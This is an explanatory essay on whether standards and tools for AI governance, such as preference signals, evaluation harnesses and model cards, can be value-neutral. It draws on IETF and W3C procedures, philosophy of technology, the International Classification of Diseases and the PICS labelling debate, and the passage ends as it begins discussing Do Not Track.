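# Can Technical Infrastructure for AI Governance Be Value-Neutral?

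## What are these tools, and what would it mean for them to be neutral?

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules and working practices people use to try to steer how AI systems are built and used. Much of it relies on technical tools, such as file formats, testing software and document templates. The makers of these tools often call them neutral, meaning that they don't favour any side in disputes over what AI companies should be allowed to do. Critics reply that a format favours someone, if only through what it leaves out. Makers and critics often mean different things by "neutral".

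A newspaper's web manager wants search engines to index the paper's articles but doesn't want AI companies to train on them, and looks for a line of code to express this. A test engineer at a government institute tests a new model on a set of exam questions and accepts the software's rule for what counts as an answer. A writer at an AI company fills in a template for intended use, test results and known limits. All three work in formats that somebody else designed, and they can record only what those formats have room for.

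The newspaper's manager is using a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how someone wants others to use a piece of content. Publishers and artists use these signals to tell companies they will never deal with directly what they want, and AI companies use them to learn who objects to what across more pages than any staff could read. The signals work only if both sides share a vocabulary, a fixed set of categories for stating preferences.

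The engineer's software is an evaluation harness. It gives a model test questions and scores the answers. Developers publish these scores, customers compare them and regulators may cite them. The writer's document is a model card, a structured description of a model's purpose, tests and limits. People who build on a model they did not train depend on its card for this information. A schema defines which fields the card can contain and which values are permitted in them.

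### How the IETF and the W3C make standards

A standard is an agreed specification that lets independently built systems work together. A de facto standard is one that becomes widely used because powerful parties adopt it, without a standards body's approval. One example is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner asks crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk) to stay out of parts of a site. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the large search engines followed it for decades before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal specification in 2022. Most evaluation harnesses and model-card templates are still de facto standards, and whoever maintains the code or hosts the models decides what goes into them.

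Formal standards bodies are working on preference signals. Many organisations now write AI standards, including ISO and IEEE, but *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) singles out the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) because so much of the internet and the web already depends on their specifications.

The IETF dates from 1986 and has no members, so anyone can subscribe to a mailing list and join the discussion. By the IETF's own count, more than 7,000 people a year write a document, post to a list or attend a meeting. They take part as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. Only the meetings have a fee, and all of the work is in English.

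Most of that work happens in more than a hundred working groups, which are committees with a narrow task and usually a limited life. In *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, a draft revision of the rules, Salz (2026) describes a group's charter as a contract between the group and the IETF. A prospective chair negotiates the charter with an Area Director, who manages one of the IETF's subject areas. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up mainly of the Area Directors, then approves it. The charter limits all later debate, since a chair may turn away comments outside its scope. For instance, the IETF's *AI Preferences* charter bars the group writing a preference signal for AI from working on technical enforcement.

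A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit on any topic. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, also a draft revision, stress that an Internet-Draft has no official standing and expires after six months without changes. A working group may adopt the draft, but a newcomers' guide on the AI Preferences group's IETF site warns that adoption does not imply that the group agrees with the contents. After rounds of revision, the chair issues a last call inside the group, an Area Director reviews the text, the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment, and the IESG decides whether to approve it. The IETF publishes approved documents as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"). Some RFCs are only informational or experimental. Those on the standards track start as Proposed Standards, and to become a full Internet Standard, a specification needs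 wide deployment and at least two independent implementations that work together.

Working groups do not vote, because they have no membership to determine who could. They decide by rough consensus, in which the group must address every objection but need not satisfy it. In an example from Resnick (2014), *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, most of a group wants protocol X, but one participant objects that protocol Y is simpler and more elegant. Someone replies that the group already has a great deal of working code similar to X, and that an untested Y might leave systems unable to communicate. If the chair judges that the group has weighed the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the objector still disagrees.

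Headcounts therefore matter less than one would expect. Resnick argued that a group might lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, and might have it with five in favour and a hundred against. One unanswered technical objection can hold up a popular draft, but an objection that has been answered cannot, even if many people repeat it. Practice is looser. Resnick wrote partly because he worried that groups were letting majorities win without considering the minority, and Salz's draft keeps an older formula under which the group's dominant view generally prevails.

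Much depends on the chair, who judges whether an objection reveals a technical problem. A participant who disagrees with a group's recommendation can appeal to the Area Director, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Salz and Bradner list two grounds for an appeal, which are that the group did not adequately consider the participant's views or that it made a wrong technical choice that endangers the quality of its work. Someone who objects that a technically sound design favours one industry over another has to fit the complaint under one of those grounds.

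The members of the W3C, which makes web standards such as the style-sheet language CSS, are companies, universities, charities and government bodies. Individuals cannot join, but a person whose employer is not a member may enter a working group as an "invited expert" if the group's chair and its staff contact approve. Membership fees depend on revenue, type of organisation and country. The examples for April 2026 in the W3C's *Membership Fees* range from 1,905 dollars a year for a small company in India, through 7,900 dollars for an American non-profit, to 59,500 euros for a large French company.

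W3C working groups also write specifications and look for consensus, but the W3C's members then formally review them, a step the IETF doesn't have. Each member has one representative on the Advisory Committee, under a rule set out in an earlier edition of the W3C's process (W3C, 2023). A working group and the W3C's staff, known as the Team, advance a draft to Candidate Recommendation. The Advisory Committee reviews the draft, and if it passes, it becomes a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard. According to *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), this review used to be a separate, later stage but now takes place at the Candidate stage. The Team first tries to settle any formal objection. If it can't, it writes a report and a body called the Council decides, according to the W3C.

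Formally, a hobbyist and an engineer from a large search company have equal standing at the IETF, and a small charity and that search company each have one representative on the W3C's committee. But large employers can still pay more people to follow the mailing lists.

Neither body can make anyone comply. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something for those who want to do it, with no attempt to mandate or police its use. Law and market power can still make compliance less voluntary. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can use a machine-readable reservation to keep their online works out of commercial text and data mining, so a signal that its designers meant as a request may carry weight in court. Even without a law, if the crawler that brings a site most of its visitors reads only one format,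 the site's owner has little choice but to use that format.

### Four senses of neutrality

A tool is value-neutral if it favours no contested view of what is good or fair. This definition doesn't specify whether to look for favouring in the designers' intentions, the tool's results, the reasons for the design or the process that produced it. Political philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten reduced the problem to a simple schema in which a state, with certain intentions, adopts a policy that has certain expected effects. Neutrality can apply to different parts of this schema. Patten also distinguished two kinds of intention, which are what a policy seeks to bring about and the fundamental reason for adopting it.

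Replacing "the state" here with "designers", and "ideas of a good life" with "parties or values", gives three senses of neutrality. A fourth comes from the standards bodies' own ideals.

- Neutrality of aim: the designers do not intend to advance one party's values or interests over another's.
- Neutrality of effect: the tool, once in use, does not make some parties or values better off than others.
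- Neutrality of justification: each design choice can be defended by reasons that do not rest on a contested view of the good.
- Procedural neutrality: all affected parties have a fair chance to shape the design.

Patten thinks neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are too easy to satisfy. Suppose legislators give the majority church a privileged status because they expect this to make citizens more willing to accept the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. Their aim and their justification are both social stability, so the policy is neutral by both standards, although most people would say it plainly takes sides.

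Neutrality of effect has the opposite weakness, because almost nothing satisfies it. Freedom of speech and religion makes dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than if a regime forced people to stay in them, and few liberals think anyone is owed compensation for this. The test also needs a baseline. A preference signal may leave publishers better off than they would be with no signal, but worse off than with a stronger one that the designers could have written.

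Patten proposes another conception, neutrality of treatment, under which a policy is neutral if it accommodates each party equally, whatever the consequences. For example, a town might open a field to any team sport and give softball and cricket players identical rights to book it. If the town has many softball players but too few cricket players to make up a game, only softball players benefit in practice. People who say that a format "treats everyone the same" usually mean something like neutrality of treatment. It is worth having, but it is not evidence of neutrality of effect.

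The analogy with the state is limited because, according to Patten, fairness gives governments a general reason to be neutral that does not bind private individuals in the same way. A volunteer who publishes a template online has no power to tax or punish, and anyone who dislikes the template can write another, so the volunteer's duty to be neutral looks weak. That duty grows stronger as a regulator or a dominant company makes the template hard to avoid.

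Procedural neutrality comes from documents like Salz and Bradner's, which describes procedures meant to be fair, open and objective, with ample opportunity for all interested parties to comment. Interested parties are a narrower group than the people affected. The design of a preference signal affects a photographer whose pictures end up in a training set, even if she has never heard of the mailing list where engineers debate it.

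A registration form can be neutral in some senses but not in others. Suppose users must select "male" or "female" before they can submit the form. It is neutral in aim if the programmer had no wish to exclude anybody. It is arguably neutral in justification too if the programmer included only two options because the payroll database stores only those values. That reason concerns compatibility and involves no opinion on what gender is, though the claim to neutrality becomes less secure once someone asks why the database has only two values. The form is not neutral in effect, because most users lose only a second, while a person who is neither male nor female must give a false answer or abandon the form. If nobody consulted such people, the form is not neutral in procedure either.

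Conversely, a second programmer adds a third box because they believe institutions ought to recognise more than two genders. This makes the effects more even, since more people can answer truthfully, but the reason for the change is a contested view about gender. A third programmer notices that nothing in the payroll depends on the answer and deletes the question. That may be the most neutral version of the form, unless someone later needs the data to find out whether the firm pays women less.

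### Mechanism and policy

Engineers who defend a tool as neutral often rely on the distinction between mechanism, which is what a system can do, and policy, which is what someone tells it to do. Operating-system researchers made this distinction a design principle in the 1970s. For example, a file system's ability to refuse to open a file for a particular user is mechanism. The administrator of each machine sets the policy by choosing which users it refuses and for which files. The designers of the file system do not need to know what the files will contain.

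The same division between mechanism and policy applies to all three kinds of tool. In a preference signal, the mechanism is a place to write "no AI training" and a shared understanding of what those words cover. The publisher's decision to write them is policy, and so is the AI company's decision to comply. A harness can run any set of questions on any model, and its users choose the questions and the pass mark. A model-card schema provides fields for information such as training data, and a regulator or a customer decides whether developers must fill them in and what happens if they don't.

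The claim that a tool "provides mechanism, not policy" means that the people who use it make the contested decisions. Of the four senses of neutrality, this is closest to neutrality of justification, because the designer defends each feature by what it enables people to do, without saying whether they should do it.

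## Can a technical object or a standard carry values?

Some people go further and think that every tool is neutral, whatever its designer intended. Philosophers call this the neutrality thesis. It holds that only people have values, and that an object is good or bad only because of how people use it. On this view, a knife is equally neutral whether someone uses it to peel an orange or to commit murder.

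Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, but it is common elsewhere. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Fry pointed out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. People who hold this view seldom argue for it at length.

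### Pitt's case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) is an exception, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates someone to act. Objects don't endorse anything, so anyone who thinks that a bridge holds a value has to show where it is. Pitt imagines looking for it in the engineer's drawing, where a double-headed arrow marks the bridge's height above the road. If that number is one of the designer's values, Pitt sees no principled reason to exclude the depth of the roadbed. He doesn't find a value in the finished bridge either, since it contains only brick, stone and pavement.

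It would also be hard to know whose value an object carried. At Virginia Tech, where Pitt taught, some people said the football stadium embodied a value. The university's president might see prestige in it, graduates might see everything they love about the university, and players might see a route to a professional career. Pitt thinks these values all belong to people, who use the stadium as a symbol for them.

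Pitt argues that even if objects do take on their makers' values, each would hold so many that singling one out would be arbitrary. Every object results from many decisions about materials, costs, tests and marketing, and he holds that all of them involve values, since even a decision about how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Calling technology value-laden would then mean little more than that people make decisions.

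Pitt also suspects that critics of neutrality give people a way to escape blame. If a car's brakes fail and the driver hits a child, either the driver neglected the brakes or somebody made, fitted or inspected them badly. Blaming the car would excuse whoever was at fault.

The neutrality thesis is compatible with designers having bad motives. Pitt accepts that a bigoted official might order a bridge that keeps poor people off a beach, and denies only that the bridge itself would contain the bigotry. A toolmaker who cites the thesis therefore has not shown that a tool is neutral in aim or effect. Pitt also expressly assigns responsibility to the people who designed and built the machine, as well as to its users.

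Pitt and the critics therefore disagree about the narrower question of whether an object itself can be a proper target of moral judgment, apart from its makers and users. Miller argues in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that the answer affects how engineers behave. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, later wrote that he had exploited technicians who felt no scruples because technology seemed morally neutral to them.

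### What the critics reply

The best-known reply is the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980). By "politics" Winner means arrangements of power and authority between people, and he describes two ways technology can be political. First, some technologies may require a particular political order, or at least fit it best. The environmentalist Denis Hayes, for instance, believed that a society relying on nuclear power would drift toward authoritarian rule. Winner considers such claims important but hard to establish. Second, and more often, the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute within a community. File formats and test software mostly belong in this second group.

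In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about 500,000 dollars on pneumatic moulding machines for a reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled labourers could run them, and McCormick was fighting a union of skilled moulders. By the time the company abandoned the machines after three years, the union was gone. The labourers used the machines only to make castings, and that use doesn't explain what happened to the union. The union had lost its power once McCormick installed them.

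A technology can favor some groups over others without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than 50,000 dollars, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner also cites buildings, buses and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. Pitt dismisses Winner's account of the electricity industry as conspiracy theory, but that objection doesn't apply to the harvester.

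Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, try to specify when an object has a value of its own. They start from the premise that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it positively, for example by protecting or admiring it. The usefulness of a knife gives nobody a reason to cut anything, so they doubt that usefulness alone is a real value. They look instead for objects whose function includes a "final" value, something worth having for its own sake.

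Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, which they find almost impossible to describe without mentioning people's safety. Dutch engineers design dikes to meet legal safety norms. By contrast, a hygrometer's function is only to measure humidity, even when a museum uses it to protect paintings. Someone who calls an evaluation harness neutral is in effect comparing it to a hygrometer.

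Kroes and van de Poel distinguish between intended, embodied and realized value. The designers of a speed bump intend traffic safety. The bump embodies safety if its designed shape can slow cars down, and it realizes safety when drivers do slow down. On a racetrack, the same bump might only test drivers' skill. If engineers design a dike for safety but build it so badly that it cannot hold back water, the dike does not embody safety.

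This account works better for dikes than for the harvester or a flight of steps, because it ties embodied value to what designers meant to achieve. Heyndels reports Michael Klenk's objection that it also cannot explain how an object's values change over time. Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for particular people in particular conditions. On his view, an object embodies a value if it affords something that people have reason to welcome, or a disvalue if they have reason to oppose it. A staircase affords entry to someone who can climb it but not to someone in a wheelchair, whatever the architect intended. The weakness of this approach is that objects afford too many actions for all of them to bear on the objects' values. A bread knife makes it possible to kill, but few people would say that killing is one of its values.

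Miller proposes a stricter test. An object embodies a value if its function involves that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. City benches with high bars between the seats meet this test if the bars have no good purpose except to stop homeless people from lying down. The test is less helpful for formats, since a designer can nearly always cite simplicity or compatibility as another reasonable justification.

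Miller gives a more useful answer to Pitt's charge of triviality. All human decisions involve values, but a decision built into an object can outlast the people who made it and their opinions. Making the New York subway fully accessible would mean digging up much of it and moving water pipes and power lines, though the original builders could have planned for lifts. Software can last too. In 2016 the American nuclear arsenal still relied on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks. Few people know how such systems work, so organisations hesitate to replace them, and old choices stay in force without anyone choosing them again.

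Heyndels thinks Pitt is asking for the wrong kind of description when he demands that critics point to the value. A physical description of a hammer can include its mass and shape, but not whether it is a good hammer or a broken one. Judging that requires knowing the hammer's function, and researchers routinely identify functions from documents, patterns of use and measured effects. Pitt's own example also depends on function, because brakes can "fail" only if they have a purpose, which cannot be found by physical measurement alone.

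### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges that Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, had built over the parkways of Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that the bridges were low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass under them. White people with cars could reach the public park at Jones Beach, but poor and Black people, who normally travelled by bus, could not. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

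In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges calls the bridge story counterfactual and describes it as a parable that scholars retold until it seemed beyond question. American parkways of the period generally barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, so higher bridges would not have let the buses through. Low bridges were also cheaper. Buses could reach the beaches by other roads, and few poor Black people visited Jones Beach even after many more of them owned cars.

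Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper responded by calling the story of the bridges an urban legend of their field, and Joerges replied to them in *Scams Cannot be Busted*. In the architecture magazine *Domus*, Latour (2022) offers the simpler explanation that Moses wanted to keep trucks off the parkways and said so in the plans. Latour adds that inferring a designer's intention from a design is always difficult.

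It remains plausible that Moses had the aim Caro described, though the evidence that the bridges themselves kept many people from the beach is much weaker. In 2017 the urban historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge heights and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were on average more than a foot lower than those on two parkways north of the city, so custom alone does not explain their height. Low bridges could also serve a purpose even where buses were banned, because a later government can repeal a ban far more easily than it can raise two hundred bridges. The planner Lee Koppleman made much the same point to Caro about Moses's bridges.

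The strict neutrality thesis remains vulnerable even if the Moses example fails. Heyndels points out that Pitt claims artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute him. This is why Kroes and van de Poel accept Winner's version for the sake of argument, since some city builder could have done what Winner says Moses did. The examples of McCormick's machines and the sea dikes also do not depend on Winner being right about Moses.

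But a hypothetical bridge doesn't show how often real tools favor one side. If Joerges is right, even the actual bridges would fail Miller's test, since cost and the exclusion of trucks reasonably justify their height. Anyone who accuses a real format of bias needs separate evidence of what its designers wanted and what the design did, which the bridge story conflated. Letters, minutes and interviews can reveal the designers' intentions. Identifying the design's effects requires asking what would have happened with a different design and everything else unchanged.

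### Standards and classifications

Researchers can inspect a standard by reading its text, which specifies explicitly what people can and cannot record. Sociologists have studied such texts, and the people who work with them, since the 1990s.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder followed a computer system built for biologists who studied a small worm. The designers had interviewed the biologists and built what they asked for, yet many laboratories hardly used the system because it needed an operating system and skills they lacked. Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relationship between a system and the people who use it. Water pipes are infrastructure to a cook, who never thinks about them, but to a city planner they are a problem to solve. Users learn to take a working system for granted and notice it when it breaks,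 while people whom it never fitted notice it all the time.

This helps explain why people sincerely disagree about whether a format is neutral. People whose cases fit the format rarely notice it, and many participants in standards bodies come from this group.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Star argued that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They thought this unavoidable and not necessarily bad. One of their cases is a classification of nursing work that University of Iowa researchers developed to get hospitals to recognise unrecorded tasks, such as comforting a patient. Once a task had a code, managers could credit nurses for it, but they could also time it, compare nurses and cut it. Leaving the work off the list would not have been neutral either, because the work would have stayed free from supervision but also unpaid and unnoticed.

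Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein reviewed this research in *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010). They distinguish standards that fix the features of an object, such as the thread of a screw, from those that fix terms, required results or the steps of a procedure. A preference signal's vocabulary fixes terms, and a pass mark on a safety test fixes a required result. Timmermans and Epstein doubt that standards make the world uniform, because people adapt them, work around them or ignore them. A specification's text is therefore weak evidence of its effects.

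Lawrence Busch, in *Standards: Recipes for Reality* (2011), sorted standards by what they do to people and things. Some pick a few winners, some filter out whatever falls below a threshold, some rank, and some only divide things into kinds. Busch stressed that standards exercise power anonymously, because a person rejected on the basis of a form has nobody to argue with. A standard's role can also change while its text stays the same. For example, a template that only divides models into kinds becomes a filter when a customer refuses to buy any model whose template has an empty field.

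### How a death becomes a statistic

Bowker and Star's longest example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). It grew from a list that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has run it since 1948. Governments use it to count what their citizens die of, and those counts influence where money for research and prevention goes.

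A doctor records a death on a certificate with two parts. The first lists the chain of events that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to whatever started it. The second lists other conditions that contributed. Most published tables count one cause for each death, called the "underlying cause". This is the disease or injury that began the chain, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury.

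Suppose an 84-year-old woman falls out of bed, breaks her hip, becomes bedridden and dies of pneumonia three weeks later. If the doctor records the whole chain of events, the statistics office counts an accidental fall. If the doctor writes only "pneumonia", it counts an infection. If another patient's certificate lists pneumonia in the first part and cancer in the second, coders following the rules of the tenth edition, ICD-10, generally treat the pneumonia as a consequence of the cancer and count the cancer. The patient had pneumonia at death in all three cases, but a table of underlying causes may show it in only one.

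The WHO has a good reason for counting this way. Health services can save the most lives by preventing whatever starts the chain, so they need to know how often each chain starts. But that reason depends on the goal of prevention. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients caught a fatal infection on the ward would choose a different rule, and so would a lawyer looking for the last person who could have prevented the death.

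The categories also vary in detail. ICD-10 has separate codes for falls involving wheelchairs, beds, chairs and playground equipment. It has one code for contact with venomous snakes and lizards, although the WHO estimates snakebites kill between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year. That single code is little help to a health ministry deciding which antivenoms to buy. Bowker and Star observed that the classification describes ways of dying in rich countries in more detail than ways of dying elsewhere.

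Some causes of death cannot appear in the tables. If a homeless man freezes to death, coders can record exposure to cold. ICD-10 also has a code for homelessness, but it is in a chapter that coders are not allowed to use for the underlying cause of a death. The tables therefore leave homelessness out even if everyone who compiles them believes it is harmful. A government can still count such deaths, as some cities do, but it has to set up and pay for a separate system.

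When nobody establishes a cause, the death goes into a category for ill-defined causes. Researchers who estimate the world's burden of disease call such entries "garbage codes" and use statistical models to redistribute them among real diseases. Countries with few doctors have more of these deaths, so their published figures depend more on the researchers' assumptions.

The classification can change quickly or slowly. ICD-10 had spare codes for new diseases, and the WHO assigned one to COVID-19 within weeks in early 2020. That April, it told doctors and coders not to attribute a death due to COVID-19 to another disease, such as cancer, that might have made the infection worse. Most other changes wait for a revision. ICD-11 came into effect in 2022, more than thirty years after governments had approved ICD-10. A draft replaced the older term "senility" with "old age". Researchers and advocates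 for older people feared that doctors would stop looking for treatable diseases, and the WHO changed the term to a phrase about decline associated with ageing. The critics succeeded because they knew about the draft and had the time and expertise to contest it.

### Where choices enter a format

The ICD is unusually large, but its designers faced choices that arise in any widely shared format. There are six places to look for them.

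- Categories: which differences people can record, and which cases they must treat as the same. A signal with a single category for "AI" gives a publisher no way to accept one use and refuse another.
- Defaults: what a system assumes when nobody has stated a choice. Most people never change a setting, so the default often affects more of them than all the other options together.
- Conflict rules: which of several contradictory statements counts, for example when a photographer and the website showing the photograph state different preferences.
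- Scope and exclusions: which matters the format leaves out entirely. A template without a field for energy use produces no record of energy use, however carefully people fill it in.
- Rules for extension: who may add a category, how long this takes, and what older software does with a category that it does not recognise.
- The cost of taking part in the design: the money, time, expertise and language skills that people need before they can influence any of the other choices.

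These choices interact. A missing category does little harm if anyone can add it next week, but much more if the next revision is ten years away. A large set of categories does little for people who never state a preference, because the default applies to their content.

Most of the choices are easy to find in a specification, but the cost of taking part in its development is not. To assess that cost, a critic has to look at attendance lists, travel budgets and who employed the drafters. This evidence helps assess procedural neutrality. Judging neutrality of effect also requires knowing who uses the format and what depends on it.

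### If everything is political

Engineers often object that if every category favours someone, the charge of bias applies equally to the best format and the worst one, and gives a designer no reason to prefer either. "Everything is political" would then be true but useless. This objection repeats Pitt's argument about triviality, and it is a fair complaint against critics who stop once they have found a value in a design.

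The complaint fails against a critic who compares the format with another design that people could build and adopt, keeps everything else the same, and asks who would be better or worse off. Lawrence Lessig argued this way in the 1990s when he compared labels for web content with other means of shielding children. Sometimes nobody's position would change. For example, no publisher or AI company gains if the designers of a file format separate entries with semicolons instead of commas.

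Comparing a standard with its alternatives can show that it serves some people better than others, as it does with photographic film. Miller describes the standard card that laboratories used to calibrate colours, which carried a photograph of a white woman. Laboratories that matched prints to the card often got the shades of darker skin wrong. We can see this effect without proving that the card's designers were racists. Manufacturers could have made a card with several skin tones, as Kodak eventually did, and it would have improved many customers' pictures with little disadvantage to anyone else. A design is hard to defend when an alternative would help one group and barely burden the others.

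Most alternatives have drawbacks. A format with forty categories lets people say more precisely what they want, but fewer people will fill it in correctly, and a small company may be unable to afford the software to read it. Comparing the alternatives shows who gains and who loses, but not whether the tradeoff is fair. People with different values will still disagree about that, but they will at least be disagreeing about particular gains and losses rather than about whether a format can have values.

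What is feasible also depends on timing. New York's subway builders could have included lifts for a modest sum, but adding them now is expensive. Similarly, a format's designers can change a default by editing a sentence before anyone uses it. Once millions of websites and every large crawler rely on the format, the same edit would change the meaning of files whose owners will never look at them again. A comparison made that late may correctly identify who loses from the format but leave no practical way to help them.

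## What happened when web standards bodies claimed to be neutral?

The web content labels that Lessig criticised were a W3C standard, and its designers said outright that it was neutral. In later disputes over online tracking, copy-protected video and wiretapping, a standards body had to explain whose interests its work served. Each time, somebody proposed a different design or rule, so we can compare what the body chose with what it rejected.

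### PICS and the labelling of web pages

In 1995 members of the US Congress proposed the Communications Decency Act (CDA), which would make it a crime to show "indecent" material to children online. Software companies and many free-speech advocates preferred to let parents block such material themselves. To make that practical, the W3C developed a label format called the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). Its designers included Paul Resnick of AT&T and James Miller of the W3C.

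*PICS* (Resnick and Miller, 1996) describes a format that separates rating a page from blocking it. Anyone can set up a rating service by publishing a file that lists its categories and the scale for each. The service, or the page's own author, then assigns the page a number in each category. One sample label gives a page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. A parent enters the highest number they will accept in each category, and filtering software compares these limits with the page's label. Labels can travel with the page or come from a separate server, so the Simon Wiesenthal Center could label neo-Nazi sites without their owners' cooperation.

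Resnick and Miller called PICS "values-neutral" because it could hold any categories and any criteria for applying them. They compared it to a rule that sets where a label goes on a package and which font it uses, but not its wording. This is again the distinction between mechanism and policy. The W3C explained on its home page for the format, *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)*, that it stayed value-neutral by endorsing no vocabulary. It then warned site owners that they could not do the same, since they had to pick a vocabulary to label anything.

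Lessig (1997) wrote in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* that "PICS is the devil." In *What Things Regulate Speech*, Lessig (1998) accepted that PICS was "horizontally" neutral, meaning that the Christian right and the atheist left could each have a rating system. But PICS was also "vertically" neutral, meaning that the same filter would work on a child's computer, at an employer, at an internet provider or at a national border. Lessig thought that anyone who cared about free speech should care whether a parent or a government set the filter. Users might not know that a filter existed. A search engine could use labels to drop pages from its results, and the designers had considered requiring a notice of this but rejected the idea.

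Lessig expected PICS to encourage governments and institutions to filter because it would make filtering cheaper. The designers were counting on a market in ratings. Once a company had rated the web, it could convert its ratings to new categories for far less than the original work cost. A government or school board that would never pay people to read millions of pages could then buy a suitable set of labels. Taiwan had already begun to explore a state-sponsored PICS filter for every local internet provider.

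Paul Resnick conceded part of this in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*. Asked whether easier controls would mean more of them, Resnick replied that people consume more of something when its price drops. Resnick thought a government that censored from its own list of banned addresses gained little from PICS, since a plain list worked just as well. But PICS did make it easier to force authors to label their own pages, Resnick wrote, because filters could now read the labels. It also made it practical to order providers to block pages based on private organisations' labels, which would have been difficult before. Resnick also expected governments to leave some filtering to families instead of doing it themselves, but was unsure how much.

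Lessig's alternative, which he called "CDA 2.0", would require publishers of material that the law may keep from children to check a visitor's age, using cheap digital certificates that did not reveal the visitor's name. Such a system would be hard to extend to political speech, while PICS could filter criticism of the Chinese government as easily as pornography. But CDA 2.0 would place a narrow burden on some publishers, whereas PICS burdened nobody until someone used it. Lessig admitted that his alternative put speakers under a legal threat, and that they might keep quiet if they were unsure what the law covered.

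The journalist and lawyer Mike Godwin replied much as Pitt did, saying that critics should attack bad uses of the technology and leave the technology alone. Lessig asked readers to imagine that manufacturers could cheaply make bullets that bounced off children. It would then be hollow to blame only the people who shot children, and not the manufacturers who chose to make ordinary bullets.

In *Rating the Net*, the law professor Jonathan Weinberg (1997) argued that every set of categories for labeling web pages contains value judgments, and that designers must choose between categories that can be applied consistently and categories that make the distinctions some parents want. Under a scheme called RSACi, authors rated their own pages by answering factual questions, such as whether a page showed blood. Millions of authors could apply such rules consistently, but the rules could not separate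 sex education from pornography. A rival scheme, Specs for Kids, classified pages by whether they discussed homosexuality impartially, with acceptance, or as active promotion. Some parents wanted that distinction, but people with different views would apply it differently, and the categories implied that acceptance was not impartial. Jonathan Wallace, who had published a work of reportage about Auschwitz, refused to rate it because a rating would either label it suitable for everyone or group it with pages of nude photographs.

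Weinberg worried most about pages without labels. Microsoft told publishers that a browser had to block unlabeled pages for a rating system to be useful. He expected that entertainment companies would label their pages to reach families and that a student with a home page probably wouldn't bother, so a family's filtered web would come to resemble television. Resnick called this a serious concern but thought labels did not cause it, since people avoid unknown things when they see a risk. Weinberg still concluded that ratings were an "impressive second-best solution" and did much less damage to speech than the CDA.

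By 1998 the argument had turned to what the designers had intended. The *Statement on the Intent and Use of PICS* (Reagle and Weitzner, 1998) urged that authors should label their pages only if they wished to, and that software should tell users when it blocked something. Its eight signatories included Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's director, but it had no official standing. Graham (1998), in *PICS Debate, September 1998*, pointed out that the project's charter of September 1995 already allowed filtering "somewhere in the network". The designers had therefore considered central control, though they may not have wanted state censorship.

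Joseph Reagle, a W3C policy analyst then on leave, wrote in reply to Graham that the idea of neutral technology has a "blind spot" because it assumes that a legitimate political process has already set the policy. If the government is exceeding its authority, the technology helps to determine the policy and is not neutral. His point weakens the claim to neutrality of justification, since the case for a tool that serves every government equally depends on a contested view about which governments deserve to be served.

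Lessig's forecast never had a proper test. The Supreme Court struck down the CDA's indecency rules in June 1997, which removed much of the pressure to label. Companies that rated sites preferred to keep their lists secret and their customers locked in, and Reagle noted that a shared format offered them little. The W3C declared PICS superseded on 24 November 2009. The labelling scheme ICRA went offline in September 2010, according to Archer, who had worked on it. China built its national firewall without PICS labels, as Resnick's analysis would have predicted. PICS treated every vocabulary alike, so it was neutral in Patten's sense of equal treatment. It was not designed to be neutral in its effects, and too few people labelled their pages to show what those effects would have been.

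### Do Not Track

The W3C's next attempt at a neutral signal concerned people's own data. Advertising companies place small elements on many sites to follow people from one site to the next. Starting in 2011, a W3C working group designed a header, a short line that a browser sends with every request for a page, to let people object to this tracking.

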